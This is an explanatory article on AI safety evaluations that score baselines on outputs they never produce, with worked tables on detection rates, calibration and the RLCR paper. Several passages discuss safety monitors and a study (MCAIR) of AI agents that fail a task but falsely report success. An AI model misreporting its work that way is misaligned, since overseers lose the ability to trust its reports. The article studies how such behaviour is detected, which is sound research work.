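# Baselines that cannot produce the measured quantity in AI safety comparisons

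## What does it mean to score a method on something it never outputs?

Researchers usually compare a new AI safety method with a baseline, which is an existing or simpler method. They run both on the same test cases, score each with a metric, and report the difference between the scores as the gain. This only works if both methods produce the output that the metric takes as input, and in some AI safety papers the baseline does not. For example, researchers report a detection rate for a language model with no monitor attached, or a calibration error for a model that never states how sure it is. The baseline's score then comes from a convention that the evaluator chose or from a software default.

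An invented example shows the problem at its plainest. A team has 200 transcripts of conversations with a language model, 100 harmful and 100 harmless. The team builds a monitor, a second program that reads each transcript and either flags it or lets it pass, and publishes this table:

| System | Harmful transcripts flagged | Harmless transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Model with new monitor | 90% | 8% |
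| Model without monitor | 0% | 0% |

The monitor read 100 harmful transcripts and flagged 90 of them, so its 90% is a measurement. The unmonitored model writes its side of the conversations and does not classify them, so the team had no flags to count and somebody entered a zero. Any other model in its place, however safe or dangerous, would have received the same zero. The same convention gives the unmonitored model a false alarm rate of zero, which looks better than the monitor's rate in the right-hand column, but that zero was not measured either.

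The 90-point gap is also a poor measure of the monitor's value. If someone had simply asked an ordinary chatbot whether each transcript was harmful and caught 84 of the 100, with the same 8 false alarms, the monitor's advantage over that method would be 6 points.

### What each metric takes as input

A detector takes a case (a transcript, an action, an answer) and returns a verdict on whether it is of the bad kind. Two designs are common in AI safety. A prompted judge is a language model asked to rate or flag a text or a record of actions. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

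Many detectors first give each case a score, say 0.73, and then flag every case that scores above a threshold, say 0.5. *Metrics and scoring*, a guide for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, treats these as separate steps, predicting and decision making. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, on both bad and harmless cases, so a detection rate (the share of truly bad cases that a method flags, also called the true-positive rate or recall) means little without the false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags). Each such pair of rates is an operating point; the invented monitor's is a 90% detection rate and an 8% false-positive rate. The AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the score gives no information, and 1 means it orders the cases perfectly.

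A second family of metrics evaluates confidence scores, which are meant to be higher for answers that are more likely to be correct. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the mean of (p − z)², where p is the confidence and z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower values are better for both metrics.

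Suppose a model gives each of ten answers a confidence of 0.9, and seven are correct. Its ECE is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, and its Brier score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. Its AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones is 0.5, because identical confidences do not rank the answers. Now replace every 0.9 with 0.7, an accuracy measured beforehand on held-out data. This predictor is called the base-rate constant. Its ECE is zero and its Brier score is 0.21, but its AUROC is still 0.5. *BAS* (2026), a paper on evaluating language-model confidence, describes the reverse case, in which a metric that depends only on ranking does not penalise extreme overconfidence as long as the answers are in the right order.

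Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Learning Yet?*, define a metric as any procedure that takes a model and a dataset and returns a number, which people then interpret as the model's performance. That is accurate, but it skips a step. Between the model and the number stand the model's outputs on the dataset, and those outputs have to be of the right type:

| Metric | What the method must output for every case |
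|---|---|
| Detection rate, false-positive rate | A flag, yes or no |
| AUROC | A score that orders the cases |
| ECE, Brier score | A probability between 0 and 1 |

According to scikit-learn's documentation, the Brier score requires a model that can return probabilities, while the AUROC also accepts raw scores that haven't been thresholded into yes-or-no answers. A probability can serve as a ranking score, and a threshold turns either into a flag. The reverse is impossible, so an evaluator who needs a score from a method that outputs only flags, or a flag from a method that outputs nothing, has to make it up.

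### The fault

In this fault, the metric needs an input that the baseline, as the evaluator ran it, does not produce. An evaluator, a parser or a software default supplies a filled-in value for this missing output, and the table presents the result as the baseline's own performance.

Let M be the metric, x₁ to xₙ the test cases and y their true labels. The new method f produces outputs that M accepts, so its score is M(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ); y). The baseline b does not, so the evaluator applies some rule g to what b returns and reports M(g(b(x₁)), …, g(b(xₙ)); y). If b returns nothing, g gives the same value for every test case, and the reported score depends only on g and the labels. Even if the arithmetic is correct, it is a mistake to list that score under the baseline's name.

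The qualifier "as the evaluator ran it" matters because a missing output usually results from how the experiment was set up, and only sometimes from a limit of the model. A model that answers without a confidence score will often give one if asked, and a post-hoc estimator (a procedure that obtains a confidence or risk score from a finished model without retraining it) may supply one even without asking the model.

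The closest named precedent comes from medical imaging. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2024) drew on a consortium of 62 experts and sorted 37 sources of error into a taxonomy. One category, "disregard of the properties of the algorithm output", covers empty predictions, which can make a metric divide by zero, and algorithms that give no class scores. The paper is concerned with choosing a suitable metric, and the comparison fault arises when a metric that suits one algorithm is used to score another that lacks the output. *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein, 2025) reports that more than half of the biomedical image-analysis competitions between 2018 and 2022 gave no justification for their metrics.

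When a missing output causes a division by zero, somebody is likely to notice. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Jamming Detection in 5G Open RAN* (2026), on detectors of radio jamming, reports one of its metrics as undefined when a detector produces no detections. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), which tests whether language models notice that a low-priority instruction conflicts with a higher-priority one, instead fills in a value by counting unreadable outputs and absent detections as misses. The paper states this rule openly, and it is reasonable for a monitor, since an unreadable warning doesn't alert anyone. However, it combines two kinds of failure. With one of the two monitors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 1,475 of 1,860 conflicts in the safety portion of the test, and the total alone does not show how many of the other 385 were wrong judgements and how many were outputs that the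 parser could not read.

### Four ways for the input to be missing

The unmonitored model in the invented table has no output to score. The same problem arises when a table reports an expected calibration error (ECE) for a question-answering model that replies only "Canberra", because the model never states a confidence.

A baseline can also give coarser answers than the metric requires. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, presents a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a file, and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. One planned baseline was Llama-Guard-3-8B, Meta's open safety classifier, which outputs only "safe" or "unsafe". Yang maps "safe" to allow and "unsafe" to block, and notes that Llama-Guard has no equivalent of warn or review. The paper has no score for Llama-Guard because the test machine could not reach the service that hosts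 it. Even a perfect safe-or-unsafe classifier could score at most 87.3% under this mapping, because "warn" is the right answer in 38 of the 300 test scenarios, while AgentTrust scores 95.0%.

An output in the right format that measures the wrong thing is harder to spot. A toxicity classifier scores abusive language. If an evaluator reads that score as malicious intent, a polite request for help with forging a prescription will probably rank below a football fan's swearing, and the AUROC will still compute without an error. A milder case appears among the baselines that did run in Yang's comparison. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails includes a check for incoming chat messages, which Yang gave a custom prompt and applied to agent actions. It wrongly flagged 96.2% of the safe ones. Yang attributes this to a design meant for chatbot moderation and rules out poor tuning. But the same underlying model,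 DeepSeek-V3, wrongly flagged only 7.5% when Yang prompted it directly as a judge. The model could evidently tell most safe actions from dangerous ones, so the 96.2% reflects the repurposed check together with its new prompt and is very little evidence of how NeMo Guardrails performs in the job it was built for.

In the remaining case, the baseline gives the right type of output about the right thing, but never received the information that the answer depends on. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) study agents that fail at a task and report success. Their definition combines two yes-or-no judgements: an episode is unfaithful when the final report claims that the task was completed and the record of the agent's steps does not support that conclusion. Their detector is a probe on the agent's activations. The baselines are two prompted judges, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, which see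 the task, the files and either the final answer alone, the final answer with the last 30% of the steps, or the whole record.

A judge that sees only the final answer is missing half of the comparison that defines unfaithfulness. In one episode, an agent had to summarise a PDF of court cases with a broken file reader, and it reported that it had generated and saved the summary. The same report would have been true if the file reader had worked. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that, by their definition, unfaithfulness is "difficult to judge from the final report alone". This case stretches the definition of the fault somewhat, because the judge produces a score itself and the evaluator doesn't have to fill one in. The evaluator's convention is instead the choice of what the judge may read.

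The handicap turned out smaller than the definition suggests. These are the AUROC values, averaged over the three agent models in the study:

| Detector | Final answer only | Last 30% of steps | Whole record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.792 | 0.796 | 0.772 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.776 | 0.831 | 0.829 |

The probe averages 0.922. DeepSeek-V3.2 gains about 0.05 from seeing the steps, while GPT-4o-mini does slightly worse with the whole record than with none of it. The make-up of the dataset partly explains this. Of its 3,210 episodes, 839 are honest admissions of failure, which a judge can recognise from the report alone. The other 2,371 are claims of success, 940 of them false. A judge that picked out every admission and guessed at random on the rest would have an AUROC of about 0.68. The files and the wording of the reports presumably account for much of the remainder.

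Xu and colleagues measured their headline AUROC gain of 0.086 against the strongest judge for each agent model, regardless of what that judge had seen. If they had run only the judges that saw the final answer, the same calculation would have given a gain of 0.129, which is 50% larger, with no change to the probe.

### Two things that resemble the fault

A badly tuned baseline is a much better-known cause of inflated gains. Liao and colleagues found this problem repeatedly when they reviewed 107 survey papers from across machine learning. In recommender systems, a well-tuned version of an old technique, matrix factorisation, outperformed all the newer methods. The badly tuned baseline still output recommendations, so its score was a real measurement that better tuning would raise. Tuning the unmonitored model would not change the 0% in the invented table, because none of the model's settings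 affect that number.

A baseline without a detector is valid when an outside observer can measure the outcome for any system, as with the rate of harmful actions. Xu and colleagues report another such outcome, the share of runs that end in an unfaithful report, which human annotators determined by reading what the agents wrote. For the model Qwen3-8B, under a prompt that urged it not to give up, the share was 80.9% without any monitoring and 19.7% when the probe's warnings triggered a round of self-correction. Because the annotators needed only the agents' reports, they could score the unmonitored runs and also a much simpler remedy. With a prompt asking the agent to be honest about failures, and no probe, the share was 33.1%.

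## Where do the numbers in the baseline's row come from?

When a baseline outputs nothing, anyone who knows the evaluator's convention and the labels can work out its score before running the experiment.

### Flags that nobody raised

Suppose the team from the invented example collects 1,000 new transcripts, of which 50 are harmful. For the model without a monitor, the evaluator can fill in "not flagged" 1,000 times or "flagged" 1,000 times. TP is the number of harmful transcripts flagged, FP is the number of harmless ones flagged, and FN is the number of harmful ones missed. Never flagging gives TP = 0, FP = 0 and FN = 50, while always flagging gives TP = 50, FP = 950 and FN = 0. The table below adds two metrics. Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of flagged transcripts that are harmful. The F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), combines precision and the detection rate in one number.

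| Metric | Never flag | Always flag |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 0/50 = 0% | 50/50 = 100% |
| False-positive rate | 0/950 = 0% | 950/950 = 100% |
| Precision | 0/0 | 50/1,000 = 5% |
| F1 | 0/50 = 0 | 100/1,050 ≈ 0.095 |
| Accuracy | 950/1,000 = 95% | 50/1,000 = 5% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither rule uses any information about the transcripts, yet "never flag" has a detection rate of 0% and "always flag" has a detection rate of 100%. An evaluator who enters "never flag" for the baseline has chosen the lowest possible detection rate. The same baseline would look excellent in a paper that reported accuracy, because it is right about the 95% of transcripts that are harmless.

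Only the AUROC is the same in both columns. Pairing each of the 50 harmful transcripts with each of the 950 harmless ones gives 47,500 pairs. By the formula in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019), a statistics paper, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the harmful transcript has the higher score, plus half the share of tied pairs. A constant score ties every pair, so the AUROC is 0.5 whatever the constant is.

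Precision under "never flag" is zero divided by zero, so the value in the table depends on the software. According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *precision_recall_fscore_support* sets an undefined precision to 0 by default and raises a warning. The user can instead choose 0, 1 or, since version 1.3, "not a number", which leaves undefined values out of any average. Readers of the paper learn of the warning only if the person who ran the code reports it.

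An example in scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.precision_score* shows how much this setting can change a score. A classifier is given two cases from each of three classes and puts all six in the first class. Its precision for that class is 2/6, or 0.33. Precision is undefined for the other two classes because the classifier never predicted them, so the function returns 0, 1 or "not a number" for both, depending on the setting. The average over the three classes is then 0.11, 0.78 or 0.33, respectively.

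Even the F1 of 0 for "never flag" depends on which formula the evaluator uses. In scikit-learn, F1 is undefined only when TP, FP and FN are all zero. Here FN is above zero, so F1 is 0. *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) instead calculates F1 from precision and the detection rate, which makes it undefined for any method that flags nothing.

Replacing an undefined value with 0 penalizes a method when higher values are better and rewards it when lower values are better. For example, if a method flags nothing, its precision and its false discovery rate, FP / (TP + FP), which is one minus precision, are both 0/0. Replacing both with 0 gives the method the worst possible precision and the best possible false discovery rate. Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023) note in *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* that a classifier could exploit this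 by making predictions that leave the metric undefined. They instead assign the worst attainable value, which is 0 for precision and 1 for the false discovery rate.

### What an uninformed detector would score

If a table needs a row for a method that uses no information about the cases, the evaluator can compute the best expected score for such a method. The Dutch Draw baseline flags a random share θ of the M test cases. If P of the cases are bad, it catches θP of them on average. Van de Bijl and colleagues derive the expected value of each metric from this, then pick the θ that gives the best expected value.

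F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). The number of flags is TP + FP = θM, and the number of bad cases is TP + FN = P, so the denominator is P + θM. This is fixed for a given θ, so the expected F1 is 2θP / (P + θM). It grows with θ, so the best blind strategy is to flag everything, which gives an F1 of 2P / (P + M). With 50 harmful transcripts in 1,000, that is the 0.095 in the table above.

The last column below gives scores on the 1,000 transcripts for the invented monitor, which still has a 90% detection rate and an 8% false-positive rate. It catches 45 of the 50 harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 76 of the 950 harmless ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases the method does not flag.

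| Metric | Expected score when flagging a share θ | Best blind score | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | θ | 100% (flag all) | 90% |
| Accuracy | [(1 − θ)(M − P) + θP] / M | 95% (flag none) | 91.9% |
| Precision | P / M | 5% (any θ above 0) | 37% |
| F1 | 2θP / (P + θM) | 0.095 (flag all) | 0.53 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1/2 | 0.5 (any θ) | 0.91 |

The monitor scores lower than blind guessing on detection rate and on accuracy. This is not a warning sign here, because the Dutch Draw chooses θ separately for each metric, and no single blind rule reaches both 100% detection and 95% accuracy. Van de Bijl and colleagues call it a major warning sign when a model does worse than the Dutch Draw, but they also say that detection rate is not a reliable guide to overall performance, because a blind rule can reach its maximum.

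The warning is more useful for metrics that count both false positives and false negatives. In one of their datasets, 139 of 303 patients have heart disease, and flagging every patient already gives an F1 of 0.629. They trained five standard algorithms on 90% of the patients and tested them on the rest. A decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier had a lower F1 than the Dutch Draw.

Pries and colleagues proved that no rule that ignores the content of the cases, such as flagging every twentieth transcript, has a better expected score than the Dutch Draw. The proof assumes that the cases are in random order and that the metric does not depend on that order. The order must be random because, for any fixed list of labels, some fixed list of flags matches it perfectly.

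A Dutch Draw row would show how much of the monitor's score a method could get without reading any transcripts. Its label would be accurate, but the row still wouldn't measure the unmonitored model.

### Constant confidence

A similar calculation works for confidence scores. Suppose a model answers a share a of the questions correctly and the evaluator gives every answer the same confidence c. All answers then fall into one group, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is simply the distance between c and a. The Brier score is a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c², which simplifies to (c − a)² + a(1 − a). A third metric, log loss, charges −log(c) for a correct answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one, so that confident errors are very expensive. At 60% accuracy, three natural choices of c give these values:

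| Filled-in confidence | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | infinite | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 (base-rate constant) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

If every answer is assigned a confidence of 1, the ECE and the Brier score both equal the model's error rate, 1 − a, where a is its accuracy. The log loss is infinite if any answer is wrong. A row in which the ECE, Brier score and error rate are equal is a strong sign that somebody filled in the confidence, and at least one published table has a baseline row with this pattern.

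A baseline that always reports the base rate a has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of a(1 − a). This is the lowest Brier score of any constant, because any other constant c adds (c − a)² to it. The base-rate constant is therefore the counterpart for confidence scores of the Dutch Draw, which is the best baseline for flags that ignores the input. The evaluator estimates a on held-out data, so the ECE on the test set is close to zero but rarely exactly zero.

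Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried the base-rate constant on an image classifier with an accuracy of 85.14%. They estimated the accuracy on 10,000 images and used it as the confidence for 40,000 others:

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own | 0.094 | 0.227 | 0.65 |
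| After temperature scaling | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.57 |
| Base-rate constant | 0.002 | 0.275 | 1.45 |

Temperature scaling is a standard post-hoc method that softens or sharpens all confidences with one fitted parameter. The constant easily beats it on ECE. (The Brier scores here add up errors over all 1,000 image classes, which is why the last one is larger than a(1 − a).) Accuracy stays the same because the constant changes only the confidence, not the predicted class. Chidambaram and Ge name several influential papers that report only accuracy and ECE or its variants, and readers could not detect a constant from those numbers alone. They recommend always adding the Brier score or log loss, both of which got worse in their test.

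That safeguard works because the classifier's confidences contained information about which answers were right, and replacing them with a constant removed it. It fails against a baseline with a filled-in confidence of 1, which contains no such information. Replacing 1 with the base rate always lowers the Brier score, by (1 − a)², and makes an infinite log loss finite. A new method could therefore improve on such a baseline in all three metrics without learning anything about which answers are correct. Its AUROC would still be 0.5, and Chidambaram and Ge mention the AUROC as another way to detect the trick.

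The infinite log loss may not appear in the table. An infinity sign is printed for two recalibration methods that gave some classes a probability of zero. But according to its documentation, scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.log_loss* moves every probability slightly away from 0 and 1 before taking the logarithm, by an amount that depends on how the computer stores the numbers. For 64-bit numbers the amount is about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and a wrong answer with confidence 1 has a log loss of 36.0. For 32-bit numbers it is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and the same answer has a log loss of 15.9. At 60% accuracy, the average log loss of constant confidence 1 is therefore 14.4 or 6.4, depending only on the storage format.

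### Values that parsers and graders fill in

Filled-in values are harder to notice when only some outputs are missing. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, the evaluators ask each model to end its response with a confidence between 0% and 100%. Another model, o3-mini, then judges the answer and extracts the confidence. The judge's prompt includes the instruction "Put 100 if there is no confidence score available."

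The benchmark measures calibration with a root-mean-square version of ECE, which squares the gap in each group, averages the squares and takes the square root. For a model that never states a confidence, this also comes to 1 − a. The eight models in the main results evidently stated a confidence at least sometimes, because their calibration errors are all below their error rates. GPT-4o, for example, had an accuracy of 2.7% and a calibration error of 89%, whereas a constant confidence of 100% would have given an error of 97.3%.

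Even a few missing confidences can greatly increase the calibration error, though. Suppose a model is right 5% of the time and states a confidence of 5% on nine answers out of ten, which is perfectly calibrated, but omits the confidence line on the tenth. The judge fills in 100% for the missing confidences, so the gap on those answers is 0.95 and the calibration error is √(0.1 × 0.95²), or about 0.30. Ordinary ECE would be 0.095. The results tables in *Humanity's Last Exam* don't show how many confidences the judge filled in.

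Other evaluators fill in 0.5 when a baseline gives no usable number. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 methods for detecting hallucinations, meaning fluent answers that are false or unsupported. One method prompts the model to state its confidence in its answer and uses one minus that confidence as the hallucination score. A parser looks for a number next to a word such as "confidence" or "certainty", and otherwise takes the last standalone number in the reply. If it finds neither, it assigns 0.5, which Li and colleagues describe as neutral.

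When a parser fills in 0.5 for a confidence it cannot read, the value is neutral in a ranking only if the other confidences lie evenly on both sides of it, and language models tend to state high ones. Suppose a model gives 50 correct and 50 hallucinated answers and states a confidence of 0.9 every time, but the parser cannot read the reply for 20 of the hallucinated ones. Those 20 get a hallucination score (1 minus confidence) of 0.5, and all the others get 0.1. The AUROC is 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7, although the stated confidences carry no information. If the parser filled in 1 instead, as the judge in *Humanity's Last Exam* does, the same 20 answers would be ranked least likely to be hallucinated, and the AUROC would be 0.3.

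Parser failures can also cause a poor result without being noticed. Stated confidence from the small model Llama-3.2-3B had an AUROC of 0.503 on a test of tool use. The AUROC alone doesn't show whether the model's confidence was worthless on that task or the parser found a number in very few replies.

Li and colleagues handle missing outputs differently elsewhere in the same benchmark. In another method, the model is asked whether its answer is correct, and the score is the probability it assigns to that verdict. If the probability is missing, the program converts the written verdict to 0 or 1. If the verdict is missing too, the program stops with an error instead of making up a score. Li and colleagues also drop every response in which the model declined to answer. This is fair to the detectors because they all lose the same responses, but each language model declines different questions,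 so the scores for two models come from different sets of questions.

Deciding whether a model declined to answer requires judgement. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models follow a rule to abstain when their chance of being right is below a stated threshold. One coding of the replies used a language model to judge whether each reply attempted an answer. The other counted a reply as an abstention only if its first sentence contained a phrase declaring one. For a reasoning model called RL-Zero General, the first coding counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the second counted 1%.

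The gap comes from replies that neither commit to an answer nor say they are abstaining. Under the rule, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and an abstention scores the threshold value. With a threshold of 0.75, relabeling 19% of the replies from "wrong" to "abstained" would raise a model's average score by 0.14 without changing the replies.

The language-model grader's coding is the more reliable of the two. On 240 randomly chosen replies, that grader agreed with carefully checked labels 97.1% of the time, while a grader that combined the phrase rule with a list of accepted answers agreed 83.8% of the time.

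The choice of grader also affected Moon's comparison between the models' own decisions to abstain and a simple baseline. The baseline asks the model how likely its answer is to be correct, then abstains on the same number of questions, starting with the lowest probabilities. Moon measured how many more correct answers per abstention the models' own decisions discarded than the baseline did. The phrase-based grader found almost no abstentions in three of the four main model families, so only four of the twelve models had a result. For those four, the baseline's average advantage was 0.097 with the language-model grader and 0.296 with the phrase-based one, about three times as large. Some of that increase may come from the graders' disagreement about which answers are correct, rather than about which are abstentions.

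## How much of a reported calibration gain can come from the baseline's silence?

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), a well-known paper on training language models to state how sure they are, reports that its method cuts the ECE on a question-answering test from 0.37 to 0.03. The 0.37 comes from a baseline that evidently gave a confidence of about 100% for every answer, because its ECE and Brier score both equal its error rate, as they would with a constant confidence of 1. The paper also contains most of the information needed to work out how much of the gain a simpler fix would have achieved.

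### The method and its rivals

In ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for reasoning models, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program checks the answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, whether it was well-founded or a lucky guess, and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes rewarded outputs more likely.

RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the new method, has the model state a confidence q after its answer and subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for correctness. The total reward is z − (q − z)², where z is again 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer earns −0.01.

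If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected reward simplifies to p² − (q − p)², which is highest when the stated confidence q equals p. The reward is then p², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. The reward needs the correctness term. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. This gave it a perfect Brier score and ECE of 0.00, but its accuracy was also 0.

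They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on 20,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two different paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. These included both necessary paragraphs for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The main in-domain test used 1,000 questions from the original HotpotQA, with both necessary paragraphs present.

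The paper compares seven methods. The untrained model, RLVR and RLCR each state a confidence. The other four estimate confidence in RLVR's answers post hoc. Two of these are copies of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to classify answers as correct or incorrect, one with a cross-entropy loss and one with a Brier loss. Another is a linear probe, and the last is the average probability that the RLVR model gave to the words of its answer. The last two rows below are calculated from RLVR's accuracy and do not appear in the paper.

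| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| RLVR + cross-entropy classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| RLVR + Brier classifier | 63.0% | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| RLVR + probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| RLVR + answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
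| *Constant confidence 1* | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| *Base-rate constant* | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0 |

### Did the baseline really say 100% every time?

The RLVR row is identical to the row for constant confidence 1. RLVR's average over six datasets from other domains also matches what constant confidence 1 would give, with an accuracy of 53.9%, an AUROC of 0.50, and a Brier score and ECE of 0.46.

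We can only infer from the table that the confidences were constant, because the model was free to give other values. RLVR had not trained the model to state a confidence, so Damani and colleagues added an unfinished sentence after its answer, announcing a confidence between 0 and 100, and let the model complete it. The constant therefore seems to have come from the model rather than a parser, though the metrics would be the same either way.

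The per-dataset results support the inference. On all eight test sets, RLVR's Brier score and ECE are within 0.005 of its error rate, from SimpleQA (12.4% accuracy, both metrics 0.88) to CommonsenseQA (90.8% accuracy, both 0.09). The AUROC confidence intervals are stronger evidence. Confidences that varied at random would also give an AUROC of about 0.5, but with a margin of error of several hundredths, as in most other rows. RLVR's margin is ±0.00 on seven of the eight test sets, so nearly all its confidences were tied.

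Damani and colleagues also report that RLVR's confidences lie between 85% and 100% on all datasets, and their histograms show nearly all of them in the top tenth of the scale. Judging by the scores, the confidences are at the upper end of that range. On HotpotQA, a constant confidence of 0.9 would have given an ECE of 0.27, but RLVR's was 0.37.

A better prompt helped only a little. When the RLVR model received RLCR's instructions to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34 and its Brier score from 0.37 to 0.35. Its out-of-domain ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.39. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its ECE was still only 0.09. Damani and colleagues conclude that the reward matters much more than the prompt. This is right for ECE, but without the analysis RLCR's Brier score was 0.23, about what a model would get by always giving the base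 rate as its confidence. The reported results for this experiment omit AUROC, which would show how well the model's confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones.

Because RLVR's confidence is constant, its calibration scores mostly reflect how hard the questions are. On CommonsenseQA, its ECE is 0.09, compared with 0.30 for RLCR, because it always reports 100% confidence and its accuracy is 91%. Damani and colleagues call this agreement between confidence and accuracy spurious. On HotpotQA, RLVR's confidence is no more informative than the untrained model's, but its ECE is lower than that model's 0.53 because its accuracy is 23 points higher. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) warns of this effect and adds a second metric that counts only overconfidence.

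### Splitting the gain

The Brier score allows a simple split. Let a be the accuracy of a baseline with constant confidence 1, and B the new method's Brier score. The reported improvement is (1 − a) − B. Replacing the constant 1 with the base rate a would already achieve (1 − a)² of it. For RLVR on HotpotQA, that is 0.37² = 0.137 out of a total of 0.16. The classifiers make it possible to split the remainder as well:

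| Confidence used | Brier score | Improvement on the row above | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR's own | 0.37 | | |
| Base-rate constant | 0.233 | 0.137 | 86% |
| Either classifier | 0.22 | 0.013 | 8% |
| RLCR | 0.21 | 0.010 | 6% |

About 86% of the improvement therefore requires no knowledge of individual questions. Because the published scores are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from 83% to 88%. The two smaller shares are much less certain because the Brier scores have margins of error of 0.01 to 0.02.

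The 63% is RLVR's accuracy on the test questions themselves, and an estimate from other questions could be quite different. RLVR's accuracy is only 46% on the modified HotpotQA, where paragraphs are missing. A constant confidence of 0.46 would have a Brier score of 0.26 on the original questions and account for about two-thirds of the improvement.

ECE cannot be split in this way, because the base-rate constant already has an ECE of about zero, lower than RLCR's 0.03. RLCR beats the cross-entropy classifier, whose ECE is 0.07, by 0.04, about an eighth of the 0.34 by which it beats RLVR. However, the classifier requires a second 7-billion-parameter model in both training and use, whereas RLCR needs only one model.

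Other papers report the same uninformative fall in ECE. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), temperature scaling achieved competitive ECE by lowering confidence on all questions towards the average accuracy, but AUROC stayed poor. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues trained the newer Qwen3-8B with RLCR and found that ECE fell during training while AUROC did not rise. They attribute this to the model switching between a few frequently used confidence values. In their final tests, however, RLCR had a higher average AUROC than RLVR on mathematics (0.82 against 0.73), so it changed more than the overall level of confidence.

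A constant confidence score has an AUROC of 0.5, so RLCR's 0.69 on HotpotQA shows that its scores help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The RLVR model's answer probabilities do this about as well, with an AUROC of 0.72, a difference within the margin of error of 0.04. They have a poor Brier score because they are almost all close to 1. Damani and colleagues explain that the model's reasoning usually determines the answer before the model writes it down. Rescaling the probabilities while keeping their order would leave the AUROC unchanged and could greatly improve the calibration, but the paper has no row for this. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies an order-preserving recalibration to the methods it compares. After that step, RLCR still has a lower ECE than the paper's own method, CARE, in domain, but not out of domain.

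Answer probability does much worse when paragraphs are missing. On the modified HotpotQA, its AUROC is 0.61, compared with 0.80 for RLCR and 0.77 and 0.79 for the two classifiers. So a single estimator that takes little compute is not enough to show how well a baseline's correct answers can be separated from its incorrect ones.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found another way to get better confidence estimates from an ordinary model. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with ordinary reinforcement learning and with RLCR. The confidence that each model wrote down gave an AUROC of 0.775 for the ordinary model and 0.831 for RLCR. Averaging the numbers that each model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, raised the AUROCs to 0.864 and 0.852 without retraining. RLCR lost its advantage in ranking but kept a lower Brier score (0.171 against 0.203).

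### What survives in other domains

The strongest evidence for RLCR comes from the six datasets it was not trained on. The last row is again a calculation. It assumes that an evaluator measures RLVR's 63% accuracy on HotpotQA and uses that number as the confidence on the other datasets.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
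| RLVR | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| RLVR + cross-entropy classifier | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| RLVR + Brier classifier | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
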